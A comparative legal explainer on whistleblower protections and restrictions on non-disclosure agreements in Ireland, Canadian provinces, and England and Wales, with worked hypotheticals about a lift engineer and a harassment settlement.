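The Act excludes wrongdoing that the worker or the employer has the job of detecting, investigating or prosecuting, unless it involves the employer's own act or omission. A bank's fraud investigator does not make a protected disclosure merely by reporting a customer's fraud, but she can make one by reporting that the bank ignored it. An employer might argue that finding faults was a product tester's job, but she could reply that selling a product with a known fault is an act of the employer. Another exclusion, added in 2022, covers interpersonal grievances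 and complaints about the employer that concern the worker alone.

The Irish definition of "worker" is broader than the British one. It covers former employees, contractors, agency staff, trainees, volunteers, board members and shareholders, as well as people who learn of wrongdoing while applying for a job or negotiating a contract. A former engineer who still holds shares would qualify both as a former employee and as a shareholder.

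### From the employer to the newspaper

Suppose the lift engineer with the slipping brake works in Cork. To report to her employer, she needs only information that tends to show a danger. If the company has 50 or more employees, it must run a reporting channel, acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Failing to set up a channel is an offence.

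Like her British counterpart, she may instead go straight to a prescribed person, usually a regulator, if she reasonably believes that the problem falls within its remit and that her information is substantially true. If she doesn't know which regulator to choose, she can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, an office that the 2022 Act created and the national Ombudsman holds. The Commissioner normally has 14 days to find a suitable recipient. If there isn't one, the Commissioner must accept the report, and can then demand documents and send officers into business premises.

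In Ireland, a worker can always take a concern of a kind listed in the law to an official, even when no regulator covers her industry. Britain has no equivalent official for workers in sectors without a specific prescribed person.

The Act also lets workers disclose information in three other ways without going public. They may consult a lawyer or trade union official for legal advice. Since July 2023, they may report breaches of EU law to the relevant EU body. Staff of public bodies may write to the responsible minister in certain cases, for example when they reasonably believe that the head of the organisation is complicit.

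To tell anyone else, including a journalist, the engineer must reasonably believe that her information and any allegation are substantially true. Under section 10, at least one of these must also apply:

- She has already reported substantially the same thing to her employer or through the regulatory or ministerial routes, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has already reported it to an EU body.
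- She reasonably believes that the wrongdoing may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to the authorities would expose her to penalisation or would probably not fix the problem, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

Unlike British law, section 10 does not ban acting for personal gain or require the disclosure to be reasonable in all the circumstances. The engineer could go directly to a newspaper if she reasonably believed that a brake might fail that week. She would still run some risk, because a judge might later decide that the danger was too remote for her belief to be reasonable.

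Most of these conditions come from Article 15 of the directive. Under Article 15, a worker whose employer ignores an internal report must generally report to the authorities before going public, unless the danger is imminent or she has good reason to distrust them. Ireland's section 10 is more generous, since a failed report to the employer alone meets this requirement. The directive permits this because it sets only a minimum level of protection.

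### Immunity from lawsuits

Section 14 of the Irish Act bars civil proceedings over a protected disclosure, except for defamation. The bar applies whether the employer relies on a contract, copyright or an inferred duty of confidence, so the worker does not need the public-interest defence that a British worker might need. An employer seeking an injunction before a report is made would probably have to persuade the court that the report would not be a protected disclosure.

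In a defamation case, the worker can claim qualified privilege, a defence that fails if she acted with malice. This may protect her less than Article 21 of the directive requires, because it says a person who reports properly "shall not incur liability of any kind", including for defamation. A worker who had reported a breach of EU law could ask the court to interpret the Irish defence in the light of Article 21.

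Article 21 also deals with secrecy terms. People who report or go public in accordance with the directive do not violate "any restriction on disclosure of information", provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This condition protects employers against a worker who publishes an entire hard drive to prove one point. Section 14 has no such condition, but files unrelated to any wrongdoing would not be part of a protected disclosure.

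Under Article 21 of the directive, a worker is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information she reports unless doing so was a crime in itself. Section 14 covers only "the making of a protected disclosure", so an Irish employer might try to sue a worker for copying documents, much as Payone did in England. The worker would then have to rely on the directive to support a wider reading of section 14.

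Irish law is also more lenient than British law about disclosures that are offences. Under section 15 of the Irish Act, a person accused of an offence for disclosing information has a defence if she reasonably believed she was making a protected disclosure. Separate rules apply to law enforcement, defence and intelligence.

If a worker complains that her employer penalised her, the law presumes that her disclosure was the reason unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. Compensation for unfair dismissal over a disclosure can reach 260 weeks' pay, rather than the usual limit of 104. People who cannot bring the ordinary employment claims can sue for damages, and so can a third person who suffers because of someone else's disclosure.

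The 2022 Act added criminal penalties. Anyone who "hinders or attempts to hinder a worker in making a report" commits an offence, as does anyone who penalises a worker for reporting or brings vexatious proceedings against her. The maximum penalty is a €250,000 fine and two years in prison. A director or manager who consented to a company's offence, or whose neglect led to it, is also guilty. A lawyer's letter threatening to enforce a void clause looks like an attempt to hinder. It is less certain that an employer commits the offence merely by putting an overbroad clause in a contract, because this provision does not mention contracts. Even so, the risk of prosecution gives Irish employers a reason to rewrite their contract templates that British employers don't have.

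### How an NDA law came to sit in a maternity Act

These protections are of limited use to a worker who has suffered harassment. Since 2023 a complaint that concerns only her has not counted as relevant wrongdoing, and section 23 does not void a clause that bars her from disclosing it. She might qualify for protection if she reported that her manager had harassed several people or that the company routinely suppressed complaints.

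Lynn Ruane, an independent member of the Seanad, the upper house, had already proposed a law on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). She introduced her bill on 1 June 2021, according to the Oireachtas' *Employment Equality (Amendment) (Non-Disclosure Agreements) Bill 2021* (2021). The campaign group Can't Buy My Silence says in *Ireland* that it worked with her on the draft. The Irish Times' *Move to restrict use of non-disclosure agreements in workplace cases* reports that Ruane told the Seanad NDAs were widespread. It reports that the house also heard that some women were receiving as little as €5,000 in severance and having to sign an NDA.

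The bill passed its second stage without opposition after the government promised research, as Irish Legal News' *Seanad backs bill to ban NDAs in workplace sexual harassment cases* reported. The resulting study, the Government of Ireland's *The prevalence and use of Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* (March 2022), drew on publications from several countries and consultations with informed stakeholders. It concluded that employers and others commonly use NDAs in Ireland, but it could not measure how often because the agreements are secret. A minister later acknowledged "significant data gaps" in an answer in the Oireachtas (2022). Some of the stakeholders consulted for the study wanted in effect to prohibit NDAs in harassment and discrimination cases, while others wanted to regulate them because they thought NDAs had a proper role in resolving disputes.

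Ruane's bill would have regulated NDAs, allowing one only if it was the employee's "expressed wish and preference" and certain conditions were met, including independent legal advice at the employer's expense, according to Irish Legal News' *Senators back ban on abuse of NDAs*. The Seanad passed the bill on 25 October 2023. Prince Edward Island had already used it as a model for its own Act.

The equality minister, Roderic O'Gorman, did not oppose the bill but told the Seanad that it might not capture the full range of NDAs, according to the Oireachtas record of that day's debate. Ruane agreed that it did not go far enough on agreements that workers sign before anything has happened, such as terms of an employment contract. O'Gorman promised government legislation instead, and the bill never advanced in the Dáil, the lower house.

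The government restricted NDAs through a bill to let women postpone maternity leave during serious illness. Its published outline of the bill had included NDA restrictions. On 22 October 2024 the Dáil considered a motion to let its members add them to the bill, along with rules to preserve the records of Magdalen Laundries and other institutions, according to the Oireachtas' *Maternity Protection Bill 2024* (2024). The Dáil dealt with the remaining stages the next day, and the Seanad took up the amended bill the day after. The president signed it on 28 October, and the NDA rules took effect on 20 November, according to Mazza's *Changes to the Maternity Protection Act* (2024).

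The result is the Maternity Protection, Employment Equality and Preservation of Certain Records Act 2024. Stephens (2024), in *Ireland makes NDAs "the exception" in workplace disputes*, suggested that the Act passed so quickly that it might have "blind spots". Can't Buy My Silence calls it a very significant step, but notes that it omits conditions in Ruane's bill about harm to the public interest and to third parties. Without them, a worker and an employer can agree to hide a harasser's conduct even if he is likely to harass someone else.

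### What section 14B bans

The 2024 Act inserted section 14B into the Employment Equality Act 1998. Under that section, an employer "shall not enter into a non-disclosure agreement", and any such agreement is "null and void" unless an exception applies. The section itself sets no fine.

Ireland's *Maternity Protection, Employment Equality and Preservation of Certain Records Act 2024* defines an NDA as an agreement between an employer and an employee, or a provision of one, that purports to stop either of them from making a "relevant disclosure". The agreement can be oral and can go by any name, so a non-disparagement clause may qualify. "Employee" includes former employees and job applicants.

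A relevant disclosure is information about the employee's own allegation of discrimination, victimisation, harassment or sexual harassment in her job, or about anything she or the employer did in response. Unlike a protected disclosure, it qualifies regardless of who receives it. If section 14B voids a clause, the employee may tell a newspaper as freely as a regulator, subject to defamation law and any duty of confidence that exists without the clause.

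The definition addresses the gap that O'Gorman and Ruane discussed, because a broad secrecy clause in a new recruit's contract purports to keep any future complaint secret. Other gaps remain. Section 14B does not obviously cover a clause that silences a colleague who witnessed the harassment, because she has not alleged that she suffered it herself. Nor does it cover a private agreement between the victim and the harasser to which the employer is not a party. It also applies only to agreements made since it took effect, according to the law firm Philip Lee in *Non-Disclosure agreements and the Maternity Protection … Act 2024* (2025).

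The ban also applies to an employer's promises of silence, so a worker who wants the company to keep her complaint private can get a binding promise only through one of the exceptions.

### Mediation and excepted agreements

Section 14B does not apply to NDAs in settlements reached through two statutory mediation procedures, one under the Equal Status Act 2000 and the other under the Workplace Relations Act 2015. The Workplace Relations Commission (WRC), the public body that handles employment and equality complaints, runs both procedures. Section 14B sets no conditions for these NDAs, such as requiring the worker to have asked for secrecy, taken advice or had time to reconsider.

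The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *New restrictions on the use of NDAs in employment equality claims* that private mediation does not qualify, and expects that WRC mediation may become more popular with employers. That would weaken the Act, because employers could use WRC mediation to obtain the silence they can no longer demand elsewhere. In the 2023 Seanad debate, one senator warned that sweeping NDAs had become normal in WRC settlements of customers' discrimination claims against businesses. The senator also complained that workers who cannot afford a lawyer may face an employer who has one.

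Outside mediation, the parties need an "excepted" agreement. The employee must request it and receive written advice on its legal implications from an independent lawyer before signing. The employer pays the reasonable cost of this advice. The agreement must be in writing and, as far as possible, in clear language and an accessible format. It must let her withdraw without penalty within 14 days. The employer must also give her a copy of the signed agreement.

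Under the final Act, the agreement lasts indefinitely unless the employee chooses otherwise. Ruane's bill instead made limited duration a condition, according to Can't Buy My Silence. A worker who might want to speak in ten years' time therefore has to consider a time limit before she signs.

Even an excepted agreement cannot stop her from discussing her allegation with:

- the Garda Síochána, Ireland's police
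- a lawyer
- a doctor
- a psychologist or counsellor
- an officer of the tax authority or the Ombudsman
- a trade union official
- anyone else the agreement names.

Unless the agreement names them, these people must be acting in their professional role, so a doctor listening as a friend does not count. The list omits partners, relatives and prospective employers. In 2023 Ruane read out the words of a person who could not tell a spouse or family what had happened and did not know whether telling a therapist was allowed. The Act allows a worker to tell a therapist, but she can tell her spouse only if the agreement names the spouse.

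McCann FitzGerald calls the criteria "demanding, and arguably uncertain", and the employee's request for the NDA is probably the hardest to verify. Matheson's *New Restrictions on Non-Disclosure Agreements in Equality Claims* advises employers to be careful in "on the record" conversations with employees, as opposed to their lawyers, so that nobody can say the employer offered the NDA first. An employer might get round the condition by having its lawyer tell the employee's lawyer that the company pays well only for confidential settlements, after which the employee could make the request herself. Section 14B contains no separate test of whether she made the request freely, though the written advice and the 14 days give her some protection against pressure.

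Employees also have some bargaining power. Philip Lee suggests that the Act could serve as a tool for "disgruntled employees" in negotiations. An employer that wants silence now needs the employee to request it, and she can demand payment for doing so.

### A settlement that hides a complaint and protects trade secrets

Suppose Niamh, a product manager at a Dublin software company, complains that a director sexually harassed her. In 2026 she leaves with €40,000 under a settlement drafted by the company. She did not ask for secrecy, and no mediator was involved. The agreement has five terms, and which of them remain binding depends on whether "null and void" applies to the offending provision or to the whole document.

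| Term | If only the offending provision is void | If the whole agreement is void |
|---|---|---|
| Niamh will not disclose her complaint or the investigation | Falls | Falls |
| She will not reveal the sum paid | Probably falls, because the payment was the company's response to her allegation | Falls |
| She will not criticise the company | Falls as regards her complaint, and perhaps entirely | Falls |
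| She will not disclose source code or unreleased designs | Survives | Falls, though her employment contract and the general duty of confidence may still protect them |
| She gives up her legal claims | Survives | Falls, so she can sue, and the company may ask for its money back |

Matheson takes the stricter view that the Act voids "the entire agreement" and could leave the employer exposed to claims. The wording supports the narrower reading at least as well, because if an NDA can be a "provision" of an agreement, then that provision alone can be null and void. The narrower reading also suits the Act's purpose better, because a worker who risked having to repay €40,000 would hesitate to challenge the secrecy clause.

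Even on the narrower reading, it is unclear how much of the ban on criticism would be void. Section 23 of the 2014 Act voids a term only "in so far as" it blocks a protected disclosure, but section 14B lacks those words. A court could strike out the whole clause, which would leave Niamh free to mock the company's products as well as describe the harassment, or it could narrow the clause to exclude the harassment. The same problem would arise if a single sentence about "confidential information" covered both her complaint and the company's source code. An employer can reduce the risk by keeping trade secrets in a separate clause and stating that the clause does not apply to complaints of harassment or discrimination.

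The effect of withdrawing is similarly unclear. If Niamh had signed an excepted agreement and changed her mind on the tenth day, she might have cancelled only the promise of secrecy and kept the money, or she might have undone the whole settlement. The words "without penalty" favour the first reading. Cautious employers will probably wait until the fifteenth day to pay.

Section 23 may void the trade-secrets clause even if section 14B does not. If the source code showed that the company's product was dangerous, Niamh could send the relevant part to a regulator, and the clause would be void for that report. The regulator could then use the trade secrets only as far as necessary to follow up the report.

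When Matheson published its briefing, neither the WRC nor the Labour Court, which hears appeals from it, had considered whether section 14B voids a whole settlement. The firm expected a case in the following months. The minister has until 20 November 2029 to review how the section is working. A further review of the 2014 Act must begin by 2027.

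## Canada from 2021: provincial limits on NDAs

Prince Edward Island restricted NDAs three years before Ireland did, with an Act modelled on Lynn Ruane's Seanad bill. Ontario followed with a narrower rule for universities and colleges, and New Brunswick's legislature passed a broader bill in November 2026. All three measures deal with harassment, discrimination or similar misconduct. For private-sector workers who report other wrongdoing, Canada has no general rule like Britain's section 43J or Ireland's section 23.

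### Prince Edward Island: an NDA only if the complainant wants one

The Act received royal assent on 17 November 2021 and was set to take effect on 17 May 2022, according to Zelman and Profit in *Prince Edward Island's new Non-Disclosure Agreements Act*. They saw "considerable uncertainty" about how adjudicators would apply it because no other province had a comparable law.

Section 4 of Prince Edward Island's *Non-disclosure Agreements Act* forbids an NDA that conceals the details of a harassment or discrimination complaint, unless the NDA is the complainant's "expressed wish and preference". The ban applies to the alleged harasser and to anyone with a legal duty to prevent harassment in the place where it happened, such as an employer or a university. It therefore covers a private settlement between victim and harasser, which Ireland's section 14B does not.

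"Discrimination" has the same meaning as in the province's Human Rights Act. "Harassment" is any action or comment that can reasonably be expected to cause offence, humiliation, or physical or psychological injury. Sexual conduct is only one example, so bullying can also count, provided a statute makes the alleged conduct unlawful.

The Act's definition of an NDA is much narrower than the Irish one. It covers only a written provision in a settlement agreement, so the Act does not affect a secrecy clause that a worker signs on her first day, and it does not help her if she never settles a dispute.

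Even an NDA that the complainant wanted is enforceable only if it meets five conditions:

- She had a reasonable opportunity to take independent legal advice.
- Nobody made "undue attempts" to influence her decision about secrecy.
- The agreement does not harm a third party's health or safety, or the public interest.
- It gives her a way to waive her own confidentiality later.
- It lasts for a fixed and limited time.

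Unlike an Irish employer, an employer in Prince Edward Island does not have to pay for the complainant's legal advice. But the condition about harm to others, which Ireland left out, limits what the complainant can agree to. If the harasser still supervises other women, a court could hold the NDA void even though she asked for it. The employer cannot be sure when it signs that the NDA is valid, because the risk to others may become clear only later.

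The waiver condition could matter even more because, on a broad reading, it lets the complainant end her silence whenever she likes. An employer could argue more narrowly that she may reveal her own identity and experience but must still keep the harasser's name secret. The Act does not settle which reading is correct, and it does not limit how slow or awkward the waiver process may be.

The Act makes an NDA "null and void" if it fails any of the five conditions. The Act also voids a separate NDA between the employer and the alleged harasser if it aims to prevent a lawful investigation. But the voiding provision omits the basic requirement that the complainant wanted the NDA. A court would probably refuse to enforce a term that the Act forbids, and an employer that pressed for secrecy may also have broken the condition on undue influence. Still, the drafters could have stated explicitly that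 an NDA the complainant did not want is void.

The Act is clearer than Ireland's about how much of a settlement is void. It defines an NDA as a provision of a settlement, so only that provision is void. A non-disparagement clause is also void if it conceals details of the complaint. If Niamh, the Dublin product manager, had settled in Charlottetown instead, she could have challenged the promise of secrecy without much fear of losing her €40,000. She would still have had to keep the amount secret if the settlement required it, because the Act expressly allows that.

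### Disclosures that a valid NDA cannot block

Some conversations remain open to the complainant whatever she has signed. She may speak to:

- officials who enforce the law, on matters they can investigate, and the provincial Ombudsperson
- lawyers, doctors, nurses, psychologists, social workers and victim services
- a community elder, spiritual counsellor or counsellor who provides culturally specific services
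- a friend, relative or supporter whom the NDA names or approves.

The NDA also cannot block any disclosure that another provincial or federal statute protects or requires. She may make art about what happened, as long as it does not identify the other party or the terms of the NDA. She may also tell a prospective employer that she reached a settlement containing an NDA, without giving details of the harassment, which helps if she has to explain why she left a job suddenly. The Irish list has no equivalent of this last exception.

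These exceptions also apply to NDAs signed before the Act took effect. A woman who settled in 2015 may now talk to her therapist or the police, but the Act does not free her to talk to a newspaper.

An employer or alleged harasser who makes an NDA in breach of section 4 commits an offence and faces a fine of $2,000 to $10,000. The complainant commits no offence by signing. For a large employer, the fine is small compared with many settlements, though a conviction would publicise the dispute the NDA was supposed to hide.

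### What happened at the island's university

Most of the evidence about NDAs on the island concerns the University of Prince Edward Island (UPEI). In the news report *Use of NDAs has created 'culture of silence and fear'* (2021), Kate Tilleczek, a former professor there, said the university's NDAs had created "a culture of silence and fear". She had supported three women who signed NDAs after complaining of sexual harassment, and said she suffered retaliation for doing so. The report appeared in December 2021, after the Act received assent but before it took effect, so it describes the problem rather than the law's results.

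According to headlines collected in Can't Buy My Silence's *CBMS Canada in the News*, a report on allegations at the university drew coverage in June 2023, and that August two women who had complained of harassment there obtained a permanent release from their agreements. If they had signed before May 2022, the release went further than the Act, which would have let them speak only to the recipients it lists. The campaign group also describes the university's president and board chair as speaking about their experience of a "post-NDA era".

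This suggests that one institution changed its practice after intense public criticism. It is not evidence that the conditions work in an ordinary dispute at a hotel or a software firm that gets no press attention. When New Brunswick's government lawyers reviewed Canadian developments in February 2026, they cited no prosecution or court ruling under the island's Act, then almost four years old.

### Ontario: sexual misconduct towards students

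Ontario's rule comes from Bill 26, the Strengthening Post-secondary Institutions and Students Act, 2022, and took effect on 1 July 2023. It voids a term that directly or indirectly stops a university or college, or anyone related to it, from disclosing an allegation that an employee committed sexual misconduct towards a student. It does not cover a lecturer harassed by a dean, so it is narrower than Can't Buy My Silence's summary of it as a ban on universities using NDAs in sexual harassment cases.

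The rule mainly addresses professors who leave quietly under a confidential settlement and then find work at another university, whose managers never learn about the complaint. It applies to agreements with the accused employee, agreements with the student and collective agreements with unions. The student can still request confidentiality, on conditions similar to those in Prince Edward Island: an opportunity to get legal advice, no undue influence, a way to waive confidentiality later and a limited duration.

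### New Brunswick's Bill 5

New Brunswick's legislature passed its Non-disclosure Agreements Act, Bill 5, on 6 November 2026. A list that Can't Buy My Silence updated that month still showed royal assent as the next step. Workers in the province cannot rely on the bill until it has received assent and come into force.

Bill 5 limits NDAs in settlements of disputes about harassment, discrimination, sexual violence and other abusive conduct, according to HR Insider's *Month in Review*. The parties must enter into the NDA without duress or coercion and write it in plain language. The NDA must also give signers 30 days to review it and decide whether to revoke it, about twice as long as the Irish withdrawal period. Prince Edward Island has no withdrawal period.

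People who sign NDAs will still be able to discuss their experiences in some circumstances, such as when they seek legal advice, medical care or counselling, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Province moves to restrict NDAs* (2026). Robert McKee, the province's attorney general, said NDAs were too often part of settlements that "end up hiding harmful behaviour", especially when one side has more power than the other.

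*Law Reform Notes* (2026), a February consultation paper from the New Brunswick Office of the Attorney General, explains the thinking behind the bill. Canadian HR Reporter cautions that the paper's proposals are not necessarily in the bill, but several of them respond to weaknesses in the older laws.

The government's lawyers wanted an NDA to be valid only if the parties signed it after the misconduct. That would stop an employer from using a secrecy clause in a hiring contract, even one signed before the new law, to silence a later complaint. They also wanted every NDA to have the law's main conditions and permitted disclosures attached. A worker could then read her rights in the document itself, whereas a British worker has to know that section 43J exists.

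Another proposal would stop employers from enforcing terms that require the complainant to pay a penalty or return the settlement money after an alleged breach. Jan Wong lost her settlement under this kind of clause. An employer could still sue for damages but would have to prove a loss. Such clauses still put workers at risk elsewhere in Canada. Canadian HR Reporter mentions an Ontario worker whom an adjudicator ordered to repay a settlement over a social media post.

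The list of permitted disclosures would also have been longer than Prince Edward Island's. A complainant could have told a spouse, parent, sibling or child who agreed to keep the information confidential, even if the agreement did not name that relative. She could also have taken part in confidential research or warned another person whose health and safety might be at risk, although the lawyers expected to limit such warnings to something like an "imminent risk". This might have allowed her to warn the harasser's new assistant, but probably not to name him in a post to thousands of strangers.

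Finally, the lawyers considered a rule that would override any clause applying another place's law to the NDA. Without such a rule, an employer could choose Ontario law for the settlement and then argue that New Brunswick's conditions do not apply. Prince Edward Island's Act does not address this.

### Bills and reviews elsewhere

Opposition members and individual legislators have proposed most of the other Canadian measures, and governments have been slow to adopt them. By February 2026, bills in Nova Scotia, Manitoba, British Columbia, Ontario and the federal Senate had all failed to pass, according to the New Brunswick Office of the Attorney General. One Manitoba bill lapsed after reaching committee, where more than 20 people testified under parliamentary privilege, which protected them from being sued for what they said.

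Nova Scotia's legislature has two bills. The *Non-disclosure Agreements Act* (2025) closely follows Prince Edward Island's wording, while the *Misuse of Non-disclosure Agreements Act* (2026) also targets the concealment of violence and coercive control. In CBC News' *N.S. opposition leaders renew call to ban NDAs* (2026), opposition leaders said the government had no reason for its inaction. At the federal level, the Senate of Canada's *An Act respecting non-disclosure agreements* concerns public money and the public service, according to its summary, so it would do little for workers in private companies.

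The stages in the table come mainly from Can't Buy My Silence's list of November 2026.

| Place | Measure | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Scotia | Bill 13 (2025) | Allow NDAs on conditions like Prince Edward Island's | First reading |
| Nova Scotia | Bill 217 (2026) | Restrict NDAs that conceal violence, coercion, harassment or discrimination | First reading |
| Alberta | Bill 205 | Ban NDAs about sexual misconduct, including existing ones | In committee after second reading |
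| British Columbia | Government review | Prevent misuse but keep NDAs that a survivor chooses freely | No government bill; a 2024 opposition bill lapsed |
| Federal | Bill S-232 | Require reports on some public-sector NDAs and restrict public spending on them | In the Senate; needs a new sponsor |
| Federal | Amendment to Bill C-16 | Confirm that an NDA does not affect the right to report possible crimes to police | Accepted by the government |

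The provinces' laws on NDAs may yet become more alike. The Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes for the provinces, set up a working group on NDAs in 2023, and New Brunswick's lawyers expected the group to finish a uniform law in 2026.

### Should the complainant be able to choose secrecy?

Alberta's bill would ban NDAs about sexual misconduct outright, while New Brunswick's would allow them if the complainant freely agrees.

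Supporters of a ban doubt that many complainants have a real choice. An employer usually has more money, better legal advice and less to lose from delay, and it can make silence a condition of settlement without appearing to insist. They also argue that a complainant can have privacy without promising silence, because the employer could promise to keep her name confidential while she remained free to speak. On this view, the usual NDA protects the harasser and the employer, and calling it the victim's choice hides that. A flat ban is also easier for a worker to understand than a list of conditions.

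New Brunswick's lawyers, who favour conditions on NDAs, acknowledged that a secret settlement also harms third parties "not at the table", such as the next employee the same manager harasses. They added that people who sign NDAs often fear breaking them by accident, and may not tell even a therapist what happened.

Those who prefer conditions to a ban argue that some complainants value confidentiality, and that a ban would take away something they can offer in negotiations. In the Government of British Columbia's summary of this view, restricting NDAs could remove a tool that helps survivors to secure compensation, achieve closure and protect their privacy. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission, an official advisory body, opposed that province's bill in June 2023, fearing that fewer cases would settle, although the bill used conditions rather than a complete ban. The Canadian Bar Association,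 which represents lawyers, took a middle position that year, resolving to discourage NDAs that silence victims and whistleblowers while promoting their "fair and proper use".

The argument about privacy is weaker in Prince Edward Island, at least, because the Act there restricts only the complainant's promise of silence. An employer can promise to protect her identity without meeting any of the conditions. In Ireland, section 14B also restricts the employer's promise, so the ban's side effects on privacy are more serious.

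The argument that a ban would lower settlements is harder to dismiss, because an employer that pays extra for silence will presumably pay less once it cannot buy it. The employer would still have reasons to settle, including avoiding legal costs and a public hearing, so a ban need not end settlements. The size of the reduction matters most to someone who needs the money soon and faces a long wait for a tribunal. Prince Edward Island could test the prediction by comparing the number and value of harassment settlements before and after May 2022.

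### The British Columbia report of June 2026

The Community Legal Assistance Society, a legal aid organisation in Vancouver, investigated these questions in British Columbia. *Gender-Based Violence in the Workplace and the (Mis)Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Brewin, 2026) reports on the society's anonymous community survey, regional workshops, survey of lawyers and detailed interviews, four of which became case studies. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies.

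The report concluded that employers' internal procedures for handling gender-based violence, which here includes sexual harassment and discrimination, are ineffective. According to the report, NDAs and orders to keep investigations confidential make this worse by hiding how often the procedures fail. It also found that racialised and Indigenous people, people with disabilities and LGBTQ people face these barriers much more than white women who are not transgender.

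This kind of research can explain how an NDA affects the person who signs it. It is less useful for estimating how common the harm is, because people with a bad experience have more reason to answer a survey or tell their story. It also cannot show what would have happened to the same people under a ban, including whether their employers would have offered them less money.

Brewin recommends that the government pass legislation that "bans or significantly limits and regulates" NDAs for workplace abuse. This is more flexible than the ban stressed in *BC report urges ban on non-disclosure agreements for workplace abuse* (Gruske, 2026). At a minimum, Brewin wants an NDA to be invalid if someone pressured the complainant into signing it, and to let her share information that she needs to protect her career or finances, or to stop a serial predator. Brewin also wants the law to limit clauses that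 demand the settlement money back and threats of defamation claims, since employers can use both to intimidate complainants.

The stricter advice to employers is to refuse to use any NDAs in such cases. Some organisations have chosen a compromise without a law requiring it. According to Canadian HR Reporter, the Vancouver Symphony Orchestra promised in 2026 to give up most NDAs about sexual misconduct, except where the complainant asks for one.

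In February, the provincial government appeared to prefer setting conditions on NDAs. It was looking for ways to prevent misuse while still allowing an NDA when a survivor makes an "informed and voluntary" decision. It was also considering measures short of legislation, such as telling the public about their existing rights.

### Private-sector whistleblowers

None of these laws would help the lift engineer who is concerned about the slipping brake, because her concern is not about harassment or discrimination. Canadian law offers her some protection from retaliation, but it rarely affects the gagging clause itself.

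The broadest protection is section 425.1 of the Criminal Code, which has applied throughout Canada since 2004. An employer commits a crime if it dismisses, demotes or disciplines an employee, or otherwise harms her employment, or threatens to, in order to stop her from giving information about an offence to someone who enforces federal or provincial law. Retaliating after she gives the information is also a crime. The offence must be one that she believes the employer, or one of its officers, employees or directors, has committed or is committing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

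The section protects reports to the police or an inspector, but not to a manager or a journalist. If the brake is dangerous but breaks no law, the engineer has no offence to report. Prosecutors must prove the employer's intention beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction does not by itself give her compensation or her job back. The section also concerns harm to someone's employment, so it does not obviously cover a lawsuit against a former employee for breaking an NDA.

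Section 425.1 prevents an employer from lawfully enforcing a secrecy clause by threatening to dismiss an employee who takes evidence of a crime to the police, but it does not void any contract term either. The amendment to Bill C-16 would make the law on NDAs and the police more explicit, but it would not cover dangers that are not crimes.

In Ontario, the general employment-standards statute protects workers who assert their rights under it, such as the right to overtime pay, and a separate Act protects those who seek enforcement of workplace safety rules. New Brunswick and Saskatchewan offer broader protection. New Brunswick's Employment Standards Act forbids an employer to penalise a worker for giving information about the employer's alleged violation of any provincial or federal Act. Saskatchewan protects workers who tell a "lawful authority" about activity that is likely to result in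 an offence. In *Merk v International Association of Bridge, Structural, Ornamental and Reinforcing Iron Workers, Local 771* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that "lawful authority" included people inside the employer's organisation, so Linda Merk, a union's bookkeeper, could rely on this protection after reporting her superiors' expense claims to the union's leadership.

These rules punish retaliation but do not cancel promises of silence. However, employment-standards statutes commonly void agreements to give up the rights they create. Section 5 of Ontario's Act, for example, should defeat a clause that forbids a worker to complain to the labour ministry about unpaid wages. The same reasoning does not cover a clause that forbids her to report a faulty product, because the Act gives her no right to make that report.

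Two more specific rules do limit what a contract can forbid. According to the law firm Littler, New Brunswick will prohibit employers from using NDAs to stop employees discussing their pay, and inspectors will be able to impose penalties. Section 121.5 of Ontario's Securities Act is close to a Canadian equivalent of section 43J. It voids a provision, including one in a confidentiality agreement, to the extent that it would stop an employee from giving the Ontario Securities Commission or the police information about a suspected breach of securities law. The lift engineer could use it if her company had misled investors about the brake, but not simply because the brake was dangerous.

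Public-sector whistleblowing laws generally don't cover private companies, and they may not deal with gagging clauses either. A motion before the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick (2025) stated that employers can still use NDAs to block reports of wrongdoing, despite the province's Public Interest Disclosure Act, and urged the government to protect more people.

Where no statute applies, the engineer has to rely on judges. They can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, and outside Quebec they can apply the public-interest defence. A court would be unlikely to punish her for showing a safety inspector evidence of an offence. Judges can also order people to give evidence despite an NDA, as an Ontario court did with a former human resources executive in a case that Canadian HR Reporter mentions. If she went to a newspaper about a danger that involved no lawbreaking,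 she would have to persuade a judge that the public interest outweighed her promise of confidentiality, and no statute would specify what wrongdoing she could disclose or whom she could tell.

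## England and Wales from 2024: clauses that silence victims of crime

The Irish and Canadian misconduct laws deal mainly with harassment and discrimination, but England and Wales also have a law covering victims of any crime. Section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 lets them tell certain people about the offence, for certain purposes, despite any agreement they have signed. It took effect on 1 October 2025. Nineteen days later, ministers announced that they would replace it with a rule letting victims tell anyone, and Parliament passed that rule in April 2026. The government plans to bring the new rule into force in January 2027, so section 17 is still the law in December 2026.

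Victims already had some protection under judge-made common law. An NDA could not stop anyone from reporting a crime to the police or to "appropriate regulatory or statutory bodies", according to the government's guidance for businesses, *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* (2025). But a victim who told her husband or a counsellor what had happened might still have broken her contract. Section 17 protects some of those conversations. The note attached to the regulations that brought the section into force, *The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2025* (2025), explains that ministers produced no full impact assessment because they foresaw no significant impact on businesses, charities or public bodies.

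### Who counts as a victim

Section 1 of the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* defines a victim as someone who has suffered harm as a direct result of "being subjected to criminal conduct". Harm can be physical, mental or emotional, and it includes economic loss, so a worker qualifies whether her manager assaults her or steals from her. The Act's official notes add that nobody has to verify the harm and that a psychological condition counts even without a diagnosis.

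Some other people are also victims if they have suffered harm:

- those who saw, heard or otherwise directly experienced the effects of the crime as it happened
- close relatives of a person who died as a direct result of the crime
- children who are victims of criminal domestic abuse
- people whose birth was the direct result of a crime, such as rape.

A witness therefore counts as a victim only if she was there when the crime happened and suffered harm from it. An office worker who saw her boss attack a colleague and has slept badly since is a victim. A worker who finds forged invoices in an archive a year later does not qualify unless the forgery harmed her in some other way, such as by reducing her commission.

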